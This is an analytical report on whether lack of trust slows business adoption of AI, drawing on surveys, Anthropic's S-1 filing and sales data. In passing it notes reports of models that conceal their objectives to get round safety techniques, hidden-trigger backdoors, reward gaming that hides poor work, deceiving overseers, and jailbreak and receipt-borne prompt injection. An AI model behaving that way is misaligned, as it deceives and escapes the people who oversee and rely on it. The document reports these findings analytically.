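# Is lack of trust what holds back business use of AI? The views of industry and investors

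## What the claim says and who makes it

Business adoption of artificial intelligence (AI) means the regular use of AI in at least one function of a company, such as customer service, software development or accounting. A company meets this definition even if its only use of AI is one team answering customers' e-mails with a chatbot every day. Scaling, the move from trials to wide use in a function or across the company, is slower and costs more. Consultancies, AI companies, some investors and the US government all argue that distrust slows adoption, scaling or both. Several of them conclude that work to make AI safer pays for itself, because businesses would use more AI if they trusted it.

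### A chain of three steps

Stated in full, the claim runs like this:

1. Distrust holds back business use of AI.
2. Safety work reduces the distrust.
3. Faster business use brings in revenue, and the revenue speeds up competition between AI developers.

Sellers of AI talk mostly about distrust and how to cure it. The step about competition follows from how developers spend their money. Training a stronger model takes enormous computing power, and more customers let a developer commit to more of it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the computing commitments of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, at roughly $800 billion. An S-1 is the document a company files with the US securities regulator before first selling shares to the public. Anthropic reports on its website for prospective shareholders that its revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more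 than twelve times the figure a year earlier. At that quarter's rate, the commitments equal almost twelve years of sales, so Anthropic would need many more customers to carry out its plan.

Each step of the claim needs its own evidence. Suppose most managers in a survey name security as their reason for holding back an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out several stages of a task by itself. That supports the idea that distrust slows use, but it doesn't show whether an audit of the agent would change anybody's mind. The managers may want the seller to accept liability, or a rule from their regulator, or another year of watching other companies go first. Even if an audit does win a sale, total business use stays the same if the buyer would otherwise have bought from a rival. And a real rise in use speeds up the race only if developers were short of revenue, since they can also raise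 money from investors.

### Who says so, and what they sell

Among consultancies, McKinsey makes the claim most directly. *State of AI trust in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026), which reports on a survey of about 500 organisations, calls spending on responsible AI "not a tax on innovation" and describes trust as "the enabler of scale". McKinsey uses "responsible AI" to mean the policies, controls and staff a company uses to manage AI risks. It adds that a company cannot just buy and install these capabilities, because they take a mix of policies, processes, people and technology. Consultancies sell advice on that mix, and some also earn money from the AI itself. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, reported that Deloitte and Cognizant help Anthropic sell Claude to their own clients.

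Anthropic is the AI company most closely associated with the argument. Its founders left OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, partly because they thought it put too much weight on products and too little on safety. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Kahn that "businesses value trust and reliability" and that safety research had "synergies" with what companies want to buy. Anthropic has a commercial interest in making this argument, and its legal status gives it another reason to favor it. According to the cover pages of its *Form S-1* (2026), Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. Investors will accept that balance more easily if they believe the two rarely conflict.

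Investors make the argument for a different product, assurance, meaning outside evidence that a system is safe enough to use. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) sells standards, audits and insurance for AI agents. Emergence's *AIUC*, published by a venture capital firm that invested in the company, presents accountability as necessary for adoption, alongside capability. The lead investor, Nat Friedman, used to run the software platform GitHub. AIUC's co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that Friedman's customers there "were wary of adopting" its coding assistant, Copilot, because of intellectual-property risks. That is a second-hand recollection of one product launch, and wary customers may still buy. The founders of Mount, a rival insurer, make the strongest claim. In Y Combinator's *Mount*, a launch notice on their investor's website, they write that the bottleneck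 for agents "has moved from capability to production-grade reliability and trust".

The people and companies making this claim are less independent of one another than they look. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, invested in AIUC's first funding round of $15 million, so he gains both when agents sell and when their buyers feel they need insurance. Mount's notice on Y Combinator includes an endorsement from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The consultancy Accenture and the insurer AIG each have a chapter in the video that Anthropic made for prospective shareholders. These ties don't make the claim false, but they mean that ten people repeating it don't provide ten independent pieces of evidence.

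The US government, which has no AI product to sell, wrote in its *2025 AI Action Plan* (July 2025) that the bottleneck to AI's full potential is "the limited and slow adoption of AI", particularly in large, established organisations. The next sentence lists "distrust or lack of understanding of the technology" as one reason critical sectors such as health care are slow to adopt it, alongside complex regulation and a lack of clear standards for governance and risk. The passage therefore gives only partial support to the trust argument, because it doesn't single out distrust as the main obstacle to adoption.

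Its remedies are just as mixed. They include places where companies can test AI quickly while sharing their results, national standards for particular industries, and measurements of how much AI raises productivity at realistic tasks. Another passage covers safety research. The U.S. federal government reasons there that developers often cannot explain a model's output, so the model's behaviour is hard to predict, which makes advanced AI hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. This is a clear statement of how research could widen use, but mainly by armed forces and security agencies.

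A newer official statement is closer to the industry's position. In February 2026, the US standards agency NIST warned in *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* of "stunted adoption" unless people are confident that agents are reliable and unless agents can work with one another and with companies' data. Only the first condition concerns trust. NIST also planned to hold sessions from April on barriers to adoption in particular sectors, which suggests it did not yet know what the barriers were. The government is interested in national advantage, and one of the initiative's aims is "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". An administration with that aim would see a faster race as a benefit of the chain, while people worried about the race would see it as a harm.

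### Product safety and catastrophic-risk work

A bank buying an AI agent to settle customers' disputes over card payments would want to know whether the agent will refund the right person, and whether a fraudster could get someone else's account details by hiding instructions in an uploaded receipt. These are matters of product safety, which covers what a business buyer can notice: accuracy, security, privacy, legal compliance and predictable behaviour.

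Before releasing the model the agent runs on, the developer may also have tested whether it could help an amateur make a biological weapon. That test is part of catastrophic-risk work, the research and precautions against large-scale misuse of AI or loss of control over it. The bank can hardly tell whether the developer tested well, and the refunds would be the same either way. It also has little reason to pay extra for better testing. The bank bears the cost if the agent leaks account details, but a catastrophe would harm everyone, including the banks that chose a more careful supplier.

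Anthropic warns in its S-1 filing that autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", and that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The company adds that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident, and this limits assurance as a business. AIUC offers better insurance terms to systems that do well in its audits, which gives developers a financial reason to fix the faults the audits find. But a podcast host who invested in AIUC concedes, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*, that the market may not be able to insure against the largest risks, though he thinks the government would still gain from insurers' oversight.

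The two kinds of work overlap. Kahn wrote that many business customers feel Claude's guardrails are harder to get past than those of other models, whether the user wants instructions for a bioweapon or a company's secrets. The same defence then protects both the bank and the public, which is the best argument for treating safety as a single thing. But that argument applies only to shared techniques, and not to a decision to hold back a dangerous model, which gives the bank nothing it can use.

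Sellers have a reason to leave the distinction unclear, and readers of Anthropic's filing disagree about how far the company did so. Nolan thought its risk disclosures were perhaps the wildest from any company about to go public. Mowshowitz complained that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and treats alignment, the problem of making models act as people intend, mostly as an ordinary product issue.

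### What makes a constraint the bottleneck

A bottleneck is the constraint whose removal would raise adoption most. A constraint can affect many companies without being the bottleneck. In a hypothetical example, a company considers 100 AI projects, of which 60 fail the risk review, 70 fail the business case (they would cost more than they bring in), and 50 fail both. Removing the risk problems alone would let 10 more projects go ahead, half as many as fixing the business cases alone.

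| | Sound business case | Failed business case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Passes risk review** | 20 | 20 |
| **Fails risk review** | 10 | 50 |

Twenty projects go ahead. If the company removed every risk objection, the 10 projects that failed on risk alone would also go ahead, for a total of 30. If it fixed every business case instead, the total would be 40, so the business case is the main constraint. A manager who reports that risk "blocks" 60 projects is correct, but removing the risk objections would free only 10 of them.

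With two constraints, the one that stops more projects is always the bottleneck, so a survey that counts complaints would at least rank them correctly. With a third, such as a shortage of skilled staff, the ranking can be wrong. Risk could be the most common complaint, yet removing it would free no projects if every project with a risk objection also fails on something else.

The main obstacle can also change. Once this company has fixed its business cases, only risk holds back the remaining 60 projects. Mount's founders claim a shift of this kind, and they could be right about companies whose agents already pay for themselves but wrong about others. The two tests are also less separate in practice than in the table. If the bank answers a risk objection by having an employee check every refund, the wages may cancel out the savings, and a project that failed on risk now fails on cost.

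### The rival views

If trust is the main limit, many companies have projects that would be profitable but are blocked only by an objection about risk. The strongest evidence would be a company that rejected such a project because of risk, then approved it after an audit or an insurance policy, with price and performance unchanged. Managers' statements that they are worried are weaker evidence, because all 60 projects that fail the risk review have worried managers, but lack of trust is the only obstacle for just ten of them.

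Others think that the pace of adoption depends on cost, usefulness or organisation. If so, business use of AI should grow as prices fall, models improve and companies reorganise work, whether or not auditors certify the systems. McKinsey's own general survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), offers some support for this view. Eight in ten respondents say that AI has improved their own productivity, but the report's subtitle, "On the road to ROI" (return on investment), suggests that companies are still working towards a financial return. An employee who finishes a report by lunchtime has gained something, but the company gains only if it finds a use for the time saved.

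A less comfortable view for AI companies is that safety precautions slow the seller down. Sharma (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* that Anthropic's assessments before a release can lead it to delay a model, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use. Sharma advises boards to work out in advance what a 90-day delay would cost while computing bills keep arriving and customers still expect delivery. Limits on use can also lose sales. After Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for any lawful purpose, President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using them, and Nolan reported that the company had warned the dispute could lead other customers to delay buying or not buy at all. *Two Anthropics* (2026), a commentary for investors, describes the most likely future as one in which safety remains a competitive constraint.

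Precautions can also get in the way of existing customers. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI warned that the safeguards on its model Astra might flag legitimate activity as misuse and slow, pause or stop a user's task. This could happen to the bank's own security team when it tests its systems for weaknesses. In the same week, Anthropic was advertising 85% fewer interventions on medical and biological questions in its new models. A developer that advertises fewer interventions has presumably heard from customers that the earlier level caused them problems. The reduction could come from a more precise filter or a laxer one, and few buyers can check which.

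## What company surveys show about risk as a barrier

The best statistical support for the trust argument comes from McKinsey's AI Trust Maturity Survey of about 500 organisations, conducted between December 2025 and January 2026. Nearly two-thirds cited security and risk concerns as a barrier to fully scaling AI agents, far more than cited any other barrier. Inaccuracy was a highly relevant risk for 74%, and cybersecurity for 72%.

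Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly review of the field, gives the full list of obstacles from a survey that the Stanford University institute ran with McKinsey. Security and risk concerns were the most common at 62%, 24 points ahead of technical limitations and regulatory uncertainty (38% each). Gaps in the tools for responsible AI (36%), tight budgets (34%) and unclear business value (32%) followed. Only 1% reported no obstacle. A worry this common probably affects some companies' plans.

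The shares add up to about 300%, though, so respondents ticked about three obstacles each on average. McKinsey calls security "the top barrier" for nearly two-thirds of respondents, but the figures show only that it was the obstacle chosen most often. A manager who ticked security, budget and business value counts towards the 62%, but would still face two obstacles if an audit resolved every security concern. Most of the projects that failed the risk review in the earlier example would also have had other problems left.

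The respondents were directly responsible for, or had expertise in, AI governance, risk management or decisions on AI investment. They know the subject better than most managers do, but their jobs also affect which problems they see. Risk managers mostly see projects that have already been judged profitable, because the risk committee never hears of those the finance department rejects early. A governance team that wants more staff also has little reason to play down risk. Investment managers may give risk less weight, and a breakdown of the answers by job would show how much these differences affect the results.

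McKinsey's *Building the AI-powered organization* (2026) covers a much larger group: 10,018 leaders in 15 countries, who were asked between June and September 2025 about barriers to adopting AI at scale. Regulatory, ethical or legal concerns were the most common barrier in Europe, at 48%. In North America they tied for first at 44% with "concerns about AI itself", which came first in Asia-Pacific at 46%. Organisational problems, such as departments that don't cooperate, reached 39% or 40% in every region, and financial constraints 24% to 27%. So risk is still the top barrier when the respondents are business leaders in general, but its lead over organisational problems shrinks to between four and nine points.

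This is good evidence that worry about AI is widespread among people who don't manage risk for a living, but weaker evidence that safety work would help, because the survey categories are broad. "Concerns about AI itself" covers bias, intellectual property and the replacement of jobs. A security test would not reassure a manager who fears redundancies or one waiting for the courts to settle a copyright question.

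The worries in the trust survey are also nearly all about product safety. The listed risks closest to catastrophic risk were national security, which only 12% of respondents considered relevant, and physical safety, which only 7% did. Unintended actions by autonomous systems, which 44% considered relevant, are a partial exception, because research that prevents them could help with both product safety and catastrophic risk. Otherwise, the 62% is not evidence that work on catastrophic risk would sell more AI.

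### What McKinsey asked

McKinsey also runs a separate, older series, the State of AI surveys, which go to people at all levels and in all kinds of jobs. The two series are easy to confuse because both come from McKinsey and include figures on inaccuracy.

The State of AI surveys of 2023 and 2024 are now mainly of historical interest. Their risk questions covered only generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code. McKinsey's *The state of AI*, based on 1,491 responses from July 2024, found that companies were doing more than before to manage inaccuracy, cybersecurity and infringement of intellectual property, three of the risks that had most often caused them trouble. Use of AI grew rapidly as awareness of the risks increased, with 78% of respondents saying their organisations used AI, up from 55% in 2023.

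For the 2025 edition, McKinsey widened the risk questions to all AI. *The state of AI in 2025* (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of 1,753 people whose organisations already used AI. Inaccuracy had caused negative consequences for 30% of these organisations, and 54% were working to reduce it. Just over half of the organisations had suffered at least one negative consequence from AI.

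| Survey | What respondents reported about inaccuracy | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI trust, first round | It is a relevant risk | 60% |
| AI trust, December 2025 to January 2026 | It is a relevant risk | 74% |
| AI trust, December 2025 to January 2026 | They are actively reducing it | 71% |
| State of AI, June to July 2025 | They are working to reduce it | 54% |
| State of AI, June to July 2025 | It has had negative consequences for them | 30% |

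McKinsey dates the two rounds of the trust survey 2025 and 2026, while Stanford HAI dates them 2024 and 2025, so every number in the table could be called "the 2025 figure" for inaccuracy. None of these numbers measures how much risk holds back AI use. Nearly every company working to reduce errors in its AI already uses AI, so a high figure for mitigation could just as well be a sign of heavy use.

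Only two of these surveys include a question about what holds AI back. The trust survey covers obstacles to using agents, and the survey of 10,018 leaders covers obstacles to using AI at scale. The trust survey also has a second list, of obstacles to putting responsible AI into practice, which is easy to mistake for a list of obstacles to using AI. A company that lacks people to write an AI policy may still be using plenty of AI. Gaps in knowledge and training top this second list at 59%. They also came top in the first round, at 51%, which McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey* describes.

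### Worried companies that use AI anyway

The State of AI survey of May and June 2026, with 1,719 respondents, suggests that distrust is not stopping companies from expanding their use of AI. Among organisations that use AI, the share scaling it across the enterprise rose from 38% to 44% in a year. Among companies with revenue above $1 billion, the share scaling agents in at least one function rose from 27% to 40%. The trust survey took place in the middle of that year, so large companies were quickly expanding their use of agents at about the time risk specialists were naming security as the main obstacle.

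The two findings are compatible, because the obstacle question was about reaching *fully scaled* agents. That is a high bar, since only 7% of organisations using AI in the 2025 State of AI survey said they had fully deployed it across the organisation, while another 31% were still spreading it. A bank that uses agents on its IT help desk but not in its payments department counts as scaling agents, and its risk manager can still truthfully say that security concerns keep them out of payments.

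KPMG, another consultancy, found something similar in 2026. Cybersecurity Dive reported that three-quarters of the senior leaders KPMG surveyed at large corporations worried about the cybersecurity and privacy risks of AI tools. Even so, more than half of the organisations were deploying AI agents, and another 30% were testing them. But 43% had identified high-risk uses in which they wouldn't let agents act alone, and nearly 60% planned to have employees check each output. A simple count of adopters doesn't show these restrictions.

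KPMG also found that 49% of the companies furthest ahead with AI felt confident about managing its risks, compared with 20% of those still experimenting. KPMG attributes this to governance getting stronger as AI becomes part of real operations. If that is correct, much of the trust results from adoption, and sellers who expect trust to come before sales have the order backwards. But confident companies may also have adopted AI sooner, and a single survey can't show which explanation is right.

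A November 2026 survey of IT professionals by Riverbed, which sells software for monitoring IT systems, shows the same pattern but deserves less weight. *Companies Are Investing in AI, Despite Trusting It Less* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 63% of respondents had increased their spending on AI even as hesitation about it rose by four points. They still counted trust as a significant barrier. All of them considered agents important, and 91% said the return on their AI projects had met or exceeded their goals. Such near-unanimous answers suggest that the respondents were enthusiasts, or at least people who have to defend the projects they run.

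Bad experiences don't seem to drive many companies away either. In the 2025 State of AI survey, the respondents who reported the largest gains from AI were *more* likely than others to report negative consequences, particularly over intellectual property and compliance with regulations. Singla and colleagues suggest that ambitious companies use AI in work where mistakes matter more. Such companies have more to complain about because they do more with the technology, so a count of complaints can rise with adoption. (Companies that gave up on AI after a bad experience are missing from these figures, since only current users answered the question.)

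### Why European companies don't use AI

Nearly nine in ten respondents to McKinsey's 2026 State of AI survey say their organisations regularly use AI in at least one function. But these respondents are a poor guide to the average firm, as more than a third work for companies with revenue above $1 billion. Official statistics cover the small firms that such surveys mostly miss. According to Eurostat's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026), 20% of EU businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 8.1% in 2023.

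Eurostat also has data on why firms don't use AI. The Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry points out that these figures cover only firms that had considered using it, which were 11.1% of the total. Of these, 70% cited a lack of expertise, 54% unclear legal consequences and 53% concerns about data protection and privacy. AI World adds that 38% thought the costs too high. Only 18% said AI would be of no use to them.

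Privacy and legal concerns are clearly common in this group, and well ahead of cost, but the group is small. Since 20% of firms were already using AI, the 11.1% must be firms that considered it but did not go ahead, which leaves about 69% that had neither used nor considered it. By this arithmetic, firms with privacy concerns make up about 6% of all EU firms. An EUTechLoop analysis published by Euronews (2026) puts the share at 7.95%. The two figures don't quite match, but both are below one firm in twelve.

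If every firm with a privacy concern had dropped it and immediately adopted AI, use would have risen from 20% to between 26% and 28%. The real gain would be smaller, because most of these firms also lack expertise or have some other reason for not using AI. By comparison, use rose by 12 percentage points in the two years to 2025 with the privacy concerns still in place.

This calculation may understate the role of trust, because a firm that dismissed AI years ago after its owner read about leaks of customer data might not count as having "considered" it. But the simpler explanation for the 69% is that many small firms, such as a roofing company with twelve employees, haven't seen what AI would do for them. Better audits won't reach these firms because they aren't looking at AI products.

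Distrust alone doesn't explain the differences between countries and between firms either. Finnish firms complain most about missing data, and 11.8% of them report technical problems such as incompatible equipment, compared with 6.4% across the EU. Yet Finland has the second-highest rate of AI use in the EU, at 37.8%. In Germany, Destatis' *Enterprises using artificial intelligence (AI) technologies, by employment size class* (2026) puts use at 73% among firms with 250 or more employees and 33% among those with fewer than 50. Large firms have more customer data to lose and more lawyers to raise objections, but they also have the staff to deal with those objections. In a smaller firm without such staff, a shortage of expertise can look like a lack of trust.

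### Costs, profits and the capacity to change

The 2026 State of AI survey includes a direct question about only one constraint, operating costs. One in five respondents said these costs had limited their organisation's use of AI. Michael Chui of McKinsey explains that the price of a token, the small unit of text by which sellers bill for AI, has fallen, but companies' use of tokens has risen faster. Agents that write software are among the heaviest users.

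This 20% isn't comparable with the 62% who named security, so the two figures don't show that risk matters three times as much. The 20% refers to companies that actually used less AI than they wanted to, while the 62% is the share of specialists who ticked security on a list of obstacles. On the same list, 34% ticked budgets.

Unclear returns seem to stop companies about as rarely as worries about security do. Only 37% of respondents attribute any positive effect on EBIT (earnings before interest and taxes) to AI, about the same as the 39% of a year earlier, even though more organisations are scaling it. Although this looks like strong evidence that usefulness is the real limit, companies with no measurable profit from AI are expanding it anyway, and 60% of respondents expect their organisations to raise AI investment in the next year.

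Tara Balakrishnan, who also co-wrote the McKinsey survey, offers a third explanation: "the limiting factor is increasingly the organization's ability to absorb change". The survey gives some support for this. Nearly three-quarters of the companies that gain most from AI have fundamentally redesigned the way they work, against a quarter of the others. But the successful group had only 92 respondents, and these companies also do more to manage risks, so the results could also support the trust argument. McKinsey sells help with both reorganisation and responsible AI, and its experts on each have concluded that their own subject is what limits adoption.

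The competing constraints may also partly overlap. In KPMG's survey, 58% said that cybersecurity risks made it hard to demonstrate a return on their AI investments. As in the earlier example of the bank's refunds, paying staff to check every decision can turn a risk problem into a cost problem. The bank would then report a poor business case, even though the project would make money if the bank trusted the agent enough to check only one decision in twenty. In such cases, surveys would understate how much distrust holds back the use of AI.

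The amount that safety work could recover depends on whether the bank checks more than it needs to. If the agent gets one refund in thirty wrong, the bank is right to check and needs a more accurate agent. Developers already work on accuracy for commercial reasons, whether or not they call it safety work.

### Growth that could have been faster

Advocates of the trust argument can fairly reply to the evidence on behaviour that adoption can grow quickly and still be slower than it would be if companies trusted AI more. The share of large companies scaling agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year, but with more trust it might have reached 50%. The surveys can't rule this out, because they don't compare companies worried about risk with otherwise similar companies that aren't.

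The reply is most plausible for agents in sensitive work. In the 2026 survey, 47% of respondents said that their organisations were scaling chatbots across the enterprise, and about two in ten said the same of agents. Distrust would produce such a gap, since someone usually reads a chatbot's answer before acting on it, while an agent may make a mistake, such as sending money, before anyone can check. But agents are also newer and harder to build, which would produce a gap too. Comparing industries doesn't show which explanation is right. In 2025 healthcare, a highly sensitive field, was among the three sectors where respondents most often reported using agents. But hospitals may have been using agents to book appointments and keeping them away from treatment, in which case the average for the sector would not show that they were restricting agents in sensitive work.

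A better test would compare two tasks within the same company that cost about the same to automate and are equally hard for the agent, but differ in how much damage a mistake can do. Drafting replies to routine complaints and issuing refunds might be such a pair. If companies consistently give agents the safer task and leave the riskier one to people, even where agents make no more errors in it, then caution about risk is reducing their use of AI. In KPMG's survey, 43% reported areas that are off-limits to agents, which suggests that this happens, but the figure doesn't show how much profitable work those areas contain.

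More directly, 29% of respondents to the trust survey said that their responsible-AI policies had increased adoption by users, according to Stanford HAI. On speed, 19% said the policies got products to market faster and 16% said they slowed products down. Many of these respondents run the policies they were assessing, so even the 29%, which is well short of a majority, probably overstates the benefit.

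McKinsey could improve on all of this fairly easily, because 552 respondents completed its State of AI survey in both 2025 and 2026. It could ask them which single obstacle matters most and whether risk has led them to limit their use of AI, as it already asks about cost. A year later, it could check which companies had expanded their use. If security concerns hold companies back, those that named security should have expanded less than otherwise similar companies that named budgets or skills. If they expanded just as fast, the concern is real but isn't what holds them back.

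## Safety as a selling point to buyers and investors

Sales are a better test of the trust argument than opinions, as long as the customer's reason for buying is clear. A manager can tick "security" on a survey without having to pay more for a supplier that seems safer. Anthropic is the obvious company to examine because it presents itself as focused on safety and charges premium prices.

### Anthropic's case

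Perrigo's 2024 TIME magazine profile, *Inside Anthropic*, quotes the company's co-founder Jack Clark on its "essential bet" that "we will show in business that a safer technology makes more money". Dario Amodei's larger hope was for a "race to the top", in which a safer company's commercial success pushes rivals to become safer too. As part of this, Anthropic pledged not to release models above certain levels of capability until it had strong enough safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published similar policies.

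That imitation is evidence for the race to the top, but Anthropic's sales probably didn't cause it, because the company was still small in 2024. Kahn reported that it was heading for annualised revenue of nearly $10 billion at the end of 2025, more than ten times what it had earned in 2024. Its rivals may instead have wanted to satisfy governments or their own staff. For sales to drive the race, rivals must believe they are losing customers because Claude is safer. If they think customers prefer the code Claude writes, they will improve their own models' coding. By late 2025 OpenAI and Google had both released models that beat some of Anthropic's on coding tests.

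Amodei compared the industry to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by acting selfishly but all end up worse off. He thought the market rewarded companies for taking risks and punished them for acting responsibly. In the summer of 2022 he held back the first Claude for more safety testing, and about three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Perrigo thinks the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Holding back a finished model is a clear example of work on catastrophic risk, and no customer paid for it. The race to the top is a plan to change what the market rewards, so Anthropic's founders can believe in it without believing that safety is already profitable.

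*Your partner in safer, more responsible AI*, an undated Anthropic brochure for business customers from the time of its Claude 3.5 models, lists four findings of the company's alignment research and attaches a business risk to each. Models can behave normally until a particular phrase sets off hidden instructions, which could lead to data breaches or sabotage. They can learn to game the measure of their own performance, and so hide poor work from a manager. They can also make elaborate plans that conflict with company policy and deceive the people in charge of them. Anthropic tells buyers that it can "remove barriers to AI adoption" by dealing with such concerns.

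All four findings are of faults, though, so they give a buyer reason to be wary of every advanced model, including Claude, unless Anthropic can also show that Claude has fewer of them. Anthropic does compare Claude with other models, but on resistance to jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. It cites a public ranking that put Claude ahead of other leading models.

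The brochure's best evidence comes from Don Permezel of the software company nCino, who recalls that one of the company's first questions to suppliers was about their policies on trust and security, and that Anthropic seemed to be ahead. He then praises the model's performance even more warmly. GitLab, which makes tools for programmers, liked Claude's accurate code as well as its ability to limit unsafe or deceptive behaviour. Anthropic chose these satisfied customers for a sales document, and the safety they describe is product safety.

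Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's business in the Americas, defines the selling point even more broadly. She told Kahn that many customers prefer Claude because they trust it to do what they ask. If that counts as safety, then "safety sells" means almost the same as "products that work sell", which is true, but every developer already wants its product to work.

### Why customers chose Claude

Kahn argued that Anthropic's emphasis on safety was helping it win over big business, but most of the customers he described chose Claude for other reasons.

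| Company | Why it chose Claude |
| --- | --- |
| Salesforce | Its own customers, especially in finance and health care, felt Claude was more secure |
| Figma | Claude was consistently good at generating code |
| IBM | Claude worked well with its libraries of code, including older programming languages |
| Novo Nordisk | A system built around Claude cut the time to compile clinical trial reports from at least 12 weeks to minutes |
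| Microsoft | Claude was better at spreadsheets and presentations |

Of the five companies, only Salesforce has a reason that concerns security, and Perrigo notes that Salesforce has invested in Anthropic. Five is too few for a meaningful percentage, but Kahn was writing about safety as a commercial advantage, so his examples should, if anything, favour that view. He concluded that Claude was winning customers largely because it was better at the tasks businesses care about, above all coding.

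Safety could still have mattered in all five cases. Suppose a bank invites four suppliers to bid, rejects one that fails its security review, and buys the best performer of the other three. The bank will truthfully say it chose on performance, even though the winner also had to pass the security review. InterCapital, in a commentary for investors, describes Anthropic's position in roughly this way. It says Claude is "the default choice" in finance, law, defence and health care because buyers there screen suppliers for governance, and it credits Anthropic's published safety research and legal structure. But it gives no sales figures for those industries, and defence is an odd example because Anthropic is in open conflict with the Pentagon.

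If buyers treat safety as a minimum requirement, a developer earns money from safety work that helps it meet the requirement and little from work beyond that. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI would then need another explanation, since both companies meet the requirement at most large customers. Exceeding it can even annoy customers, which would explain why Anthropic advertised fewer interventions by its safeguards. Axios reported that some users could expect roughly 60% fewer interventions on cybersecurity, in addition to the reduction for medical and biological questions.

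In *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, Gioino (2026) recounts how airlines learned to keep the word "safety" out of their advertising because it makes passengers think of crashes. She argues that Anthropic's warnings reassure engineers, investors and business buyers but alarm the general public. One of its television advertisements opened on a burning house and asked whether people could trust AI. Gioino has no sales data. If she is right, the marketing works on the people who bring in most of Anthropic's money. But her comparison also fits the idea of a pass mark, since passengers who assume that every airline is safe choose by price and timetable.

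### What the sales figures show

Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm and investor in Anthropic, has surveyed businesses about which models they use. Its figures, which Kahn reported in December 2025, gave Anthropic about a third of the enterprise market, OpenAI 25% and Google about 20%. OpenAI disputes the numbers, pointing out that it has more than a million business customers. Anthropic claimed more than 300,000. Figures the two companies gave their investors in the summer of 2025 also put Anthropic narrowly ahead in revenue from selling direct access to models for use in other companies' software, with $3.1 billion to OpenAI's $2.9 billion. Anthropic probably was ahead in that business, but its market share doesn't show why customers chose it.

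Anthropic comes closest to an official answer in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The filing tells investors that business customers often have heightened expectations about safety, and that *to the extent* the company's focus on safety attracts them, it could lose customers if it lost that reputation. Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits if the risks come true. The warning is conditional and would be equally accurate if safety attracted 5% of customers or 50%, so it doesn't measure demand.

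The same filing reports that model versions Anthropic released in the six months to 30 September 2026 brought in over 80% of its third-quarter revenue. A very cautious buyer would test a version for months and then stay with it. Most spending instead moved to new versions almost at once, which suggests that customers wanted new capabilities. It may also have moved because some products switch to the latest model automatically, or because customers who trust the supplier feel less need to test each release. That trust, though, would come from experience with earlier versions as much as from published safety research.

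Growth has also come largely from customers Anthropic already had. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts its net revenue retention at about 900%. By the usual definition, this means that customers from a year earlier were spending nine times as much. Revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion, so if the ratio held across the whole business, those customers accounted for roughly $12 billion of the $17 billion a year later. A reputation for safety should matter most when a company first picks a supplier. Once its programmers are using Claude every day, how much they use it depends more on whether it helps them. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that the five largest customers supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so the average customer isn't typical,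 and the motives of those five companies matter a great deal.

Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026, but growth slowed to 47% in the third. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown mainly to a period when the company's models compared poorly with rivals'. He says that people disliked several versions of Claude Opus and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentions problems with data retention in Claude Fable, a product safety issue because businesses care how long a supplier keeps the data they send it. Lack of trust is therefore one of several explanations he gives, and it concerns privacy.

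Accuracy data can also help test whether customers choose safer products. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured how often models guess when they can't answer a question correctly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 guessed in 50% of such cases and Google's Gemini 4 Argon in only 4%, though the effort settings differed. A buyer who cared mainly about avoiding confident mistakes would seem likely to choose Gemini 4 Argon.

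A lower guessing rate doesn't necessarily make a model more attractive to buyers, because the rate leaves out how many questions the model gets right. Suppose one model fails on 20 questions in 100 and guesses on half of those, giving 80 correct answers and 10 wrong ones. Another fails on 50 and guesses on 4% of those, giving 50 correct answers, 2 wrong ones and 48 replies of "I don't know". A programmer who can test the code by running it may well prefer the first model, while a hospital may prefer the second. There are no public sales figures for Opus 5.5 and Argon to compare with their guessing rates, so nobody can say whether customers moved towards the model that guesses less.

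According to Fried, Anthropic also earned 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, from use that violated its policies or terms of service. Some outside experts believe that much of this use is distillation, which means asking a model enormous numbers of questions to train another model on the answers. Stopping the violations would protect Anthropic from copycats and could keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, but it would reduce sales at first.

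### How investors value it

Investors have put more money behind growth than behind safety as such, judging by the reasons they give. Tomasz Tunguz of the venture capital firm Theory Ventures told readers that the case for a very high valuation was simple: Anthropic had grown quickly, with high margins, and had made an operating profit. The case against was that it had promised $637 billion for computing under contracts it couldn't cancel, with no guarantee that customers would stay. Safety appears on neither side of the argument as Fried reports it. (Anthropic's later amendment put the total for computing and infrastructure at about $895 billion, and its operating profit turned into a loss of $567 million in the third quarter.)

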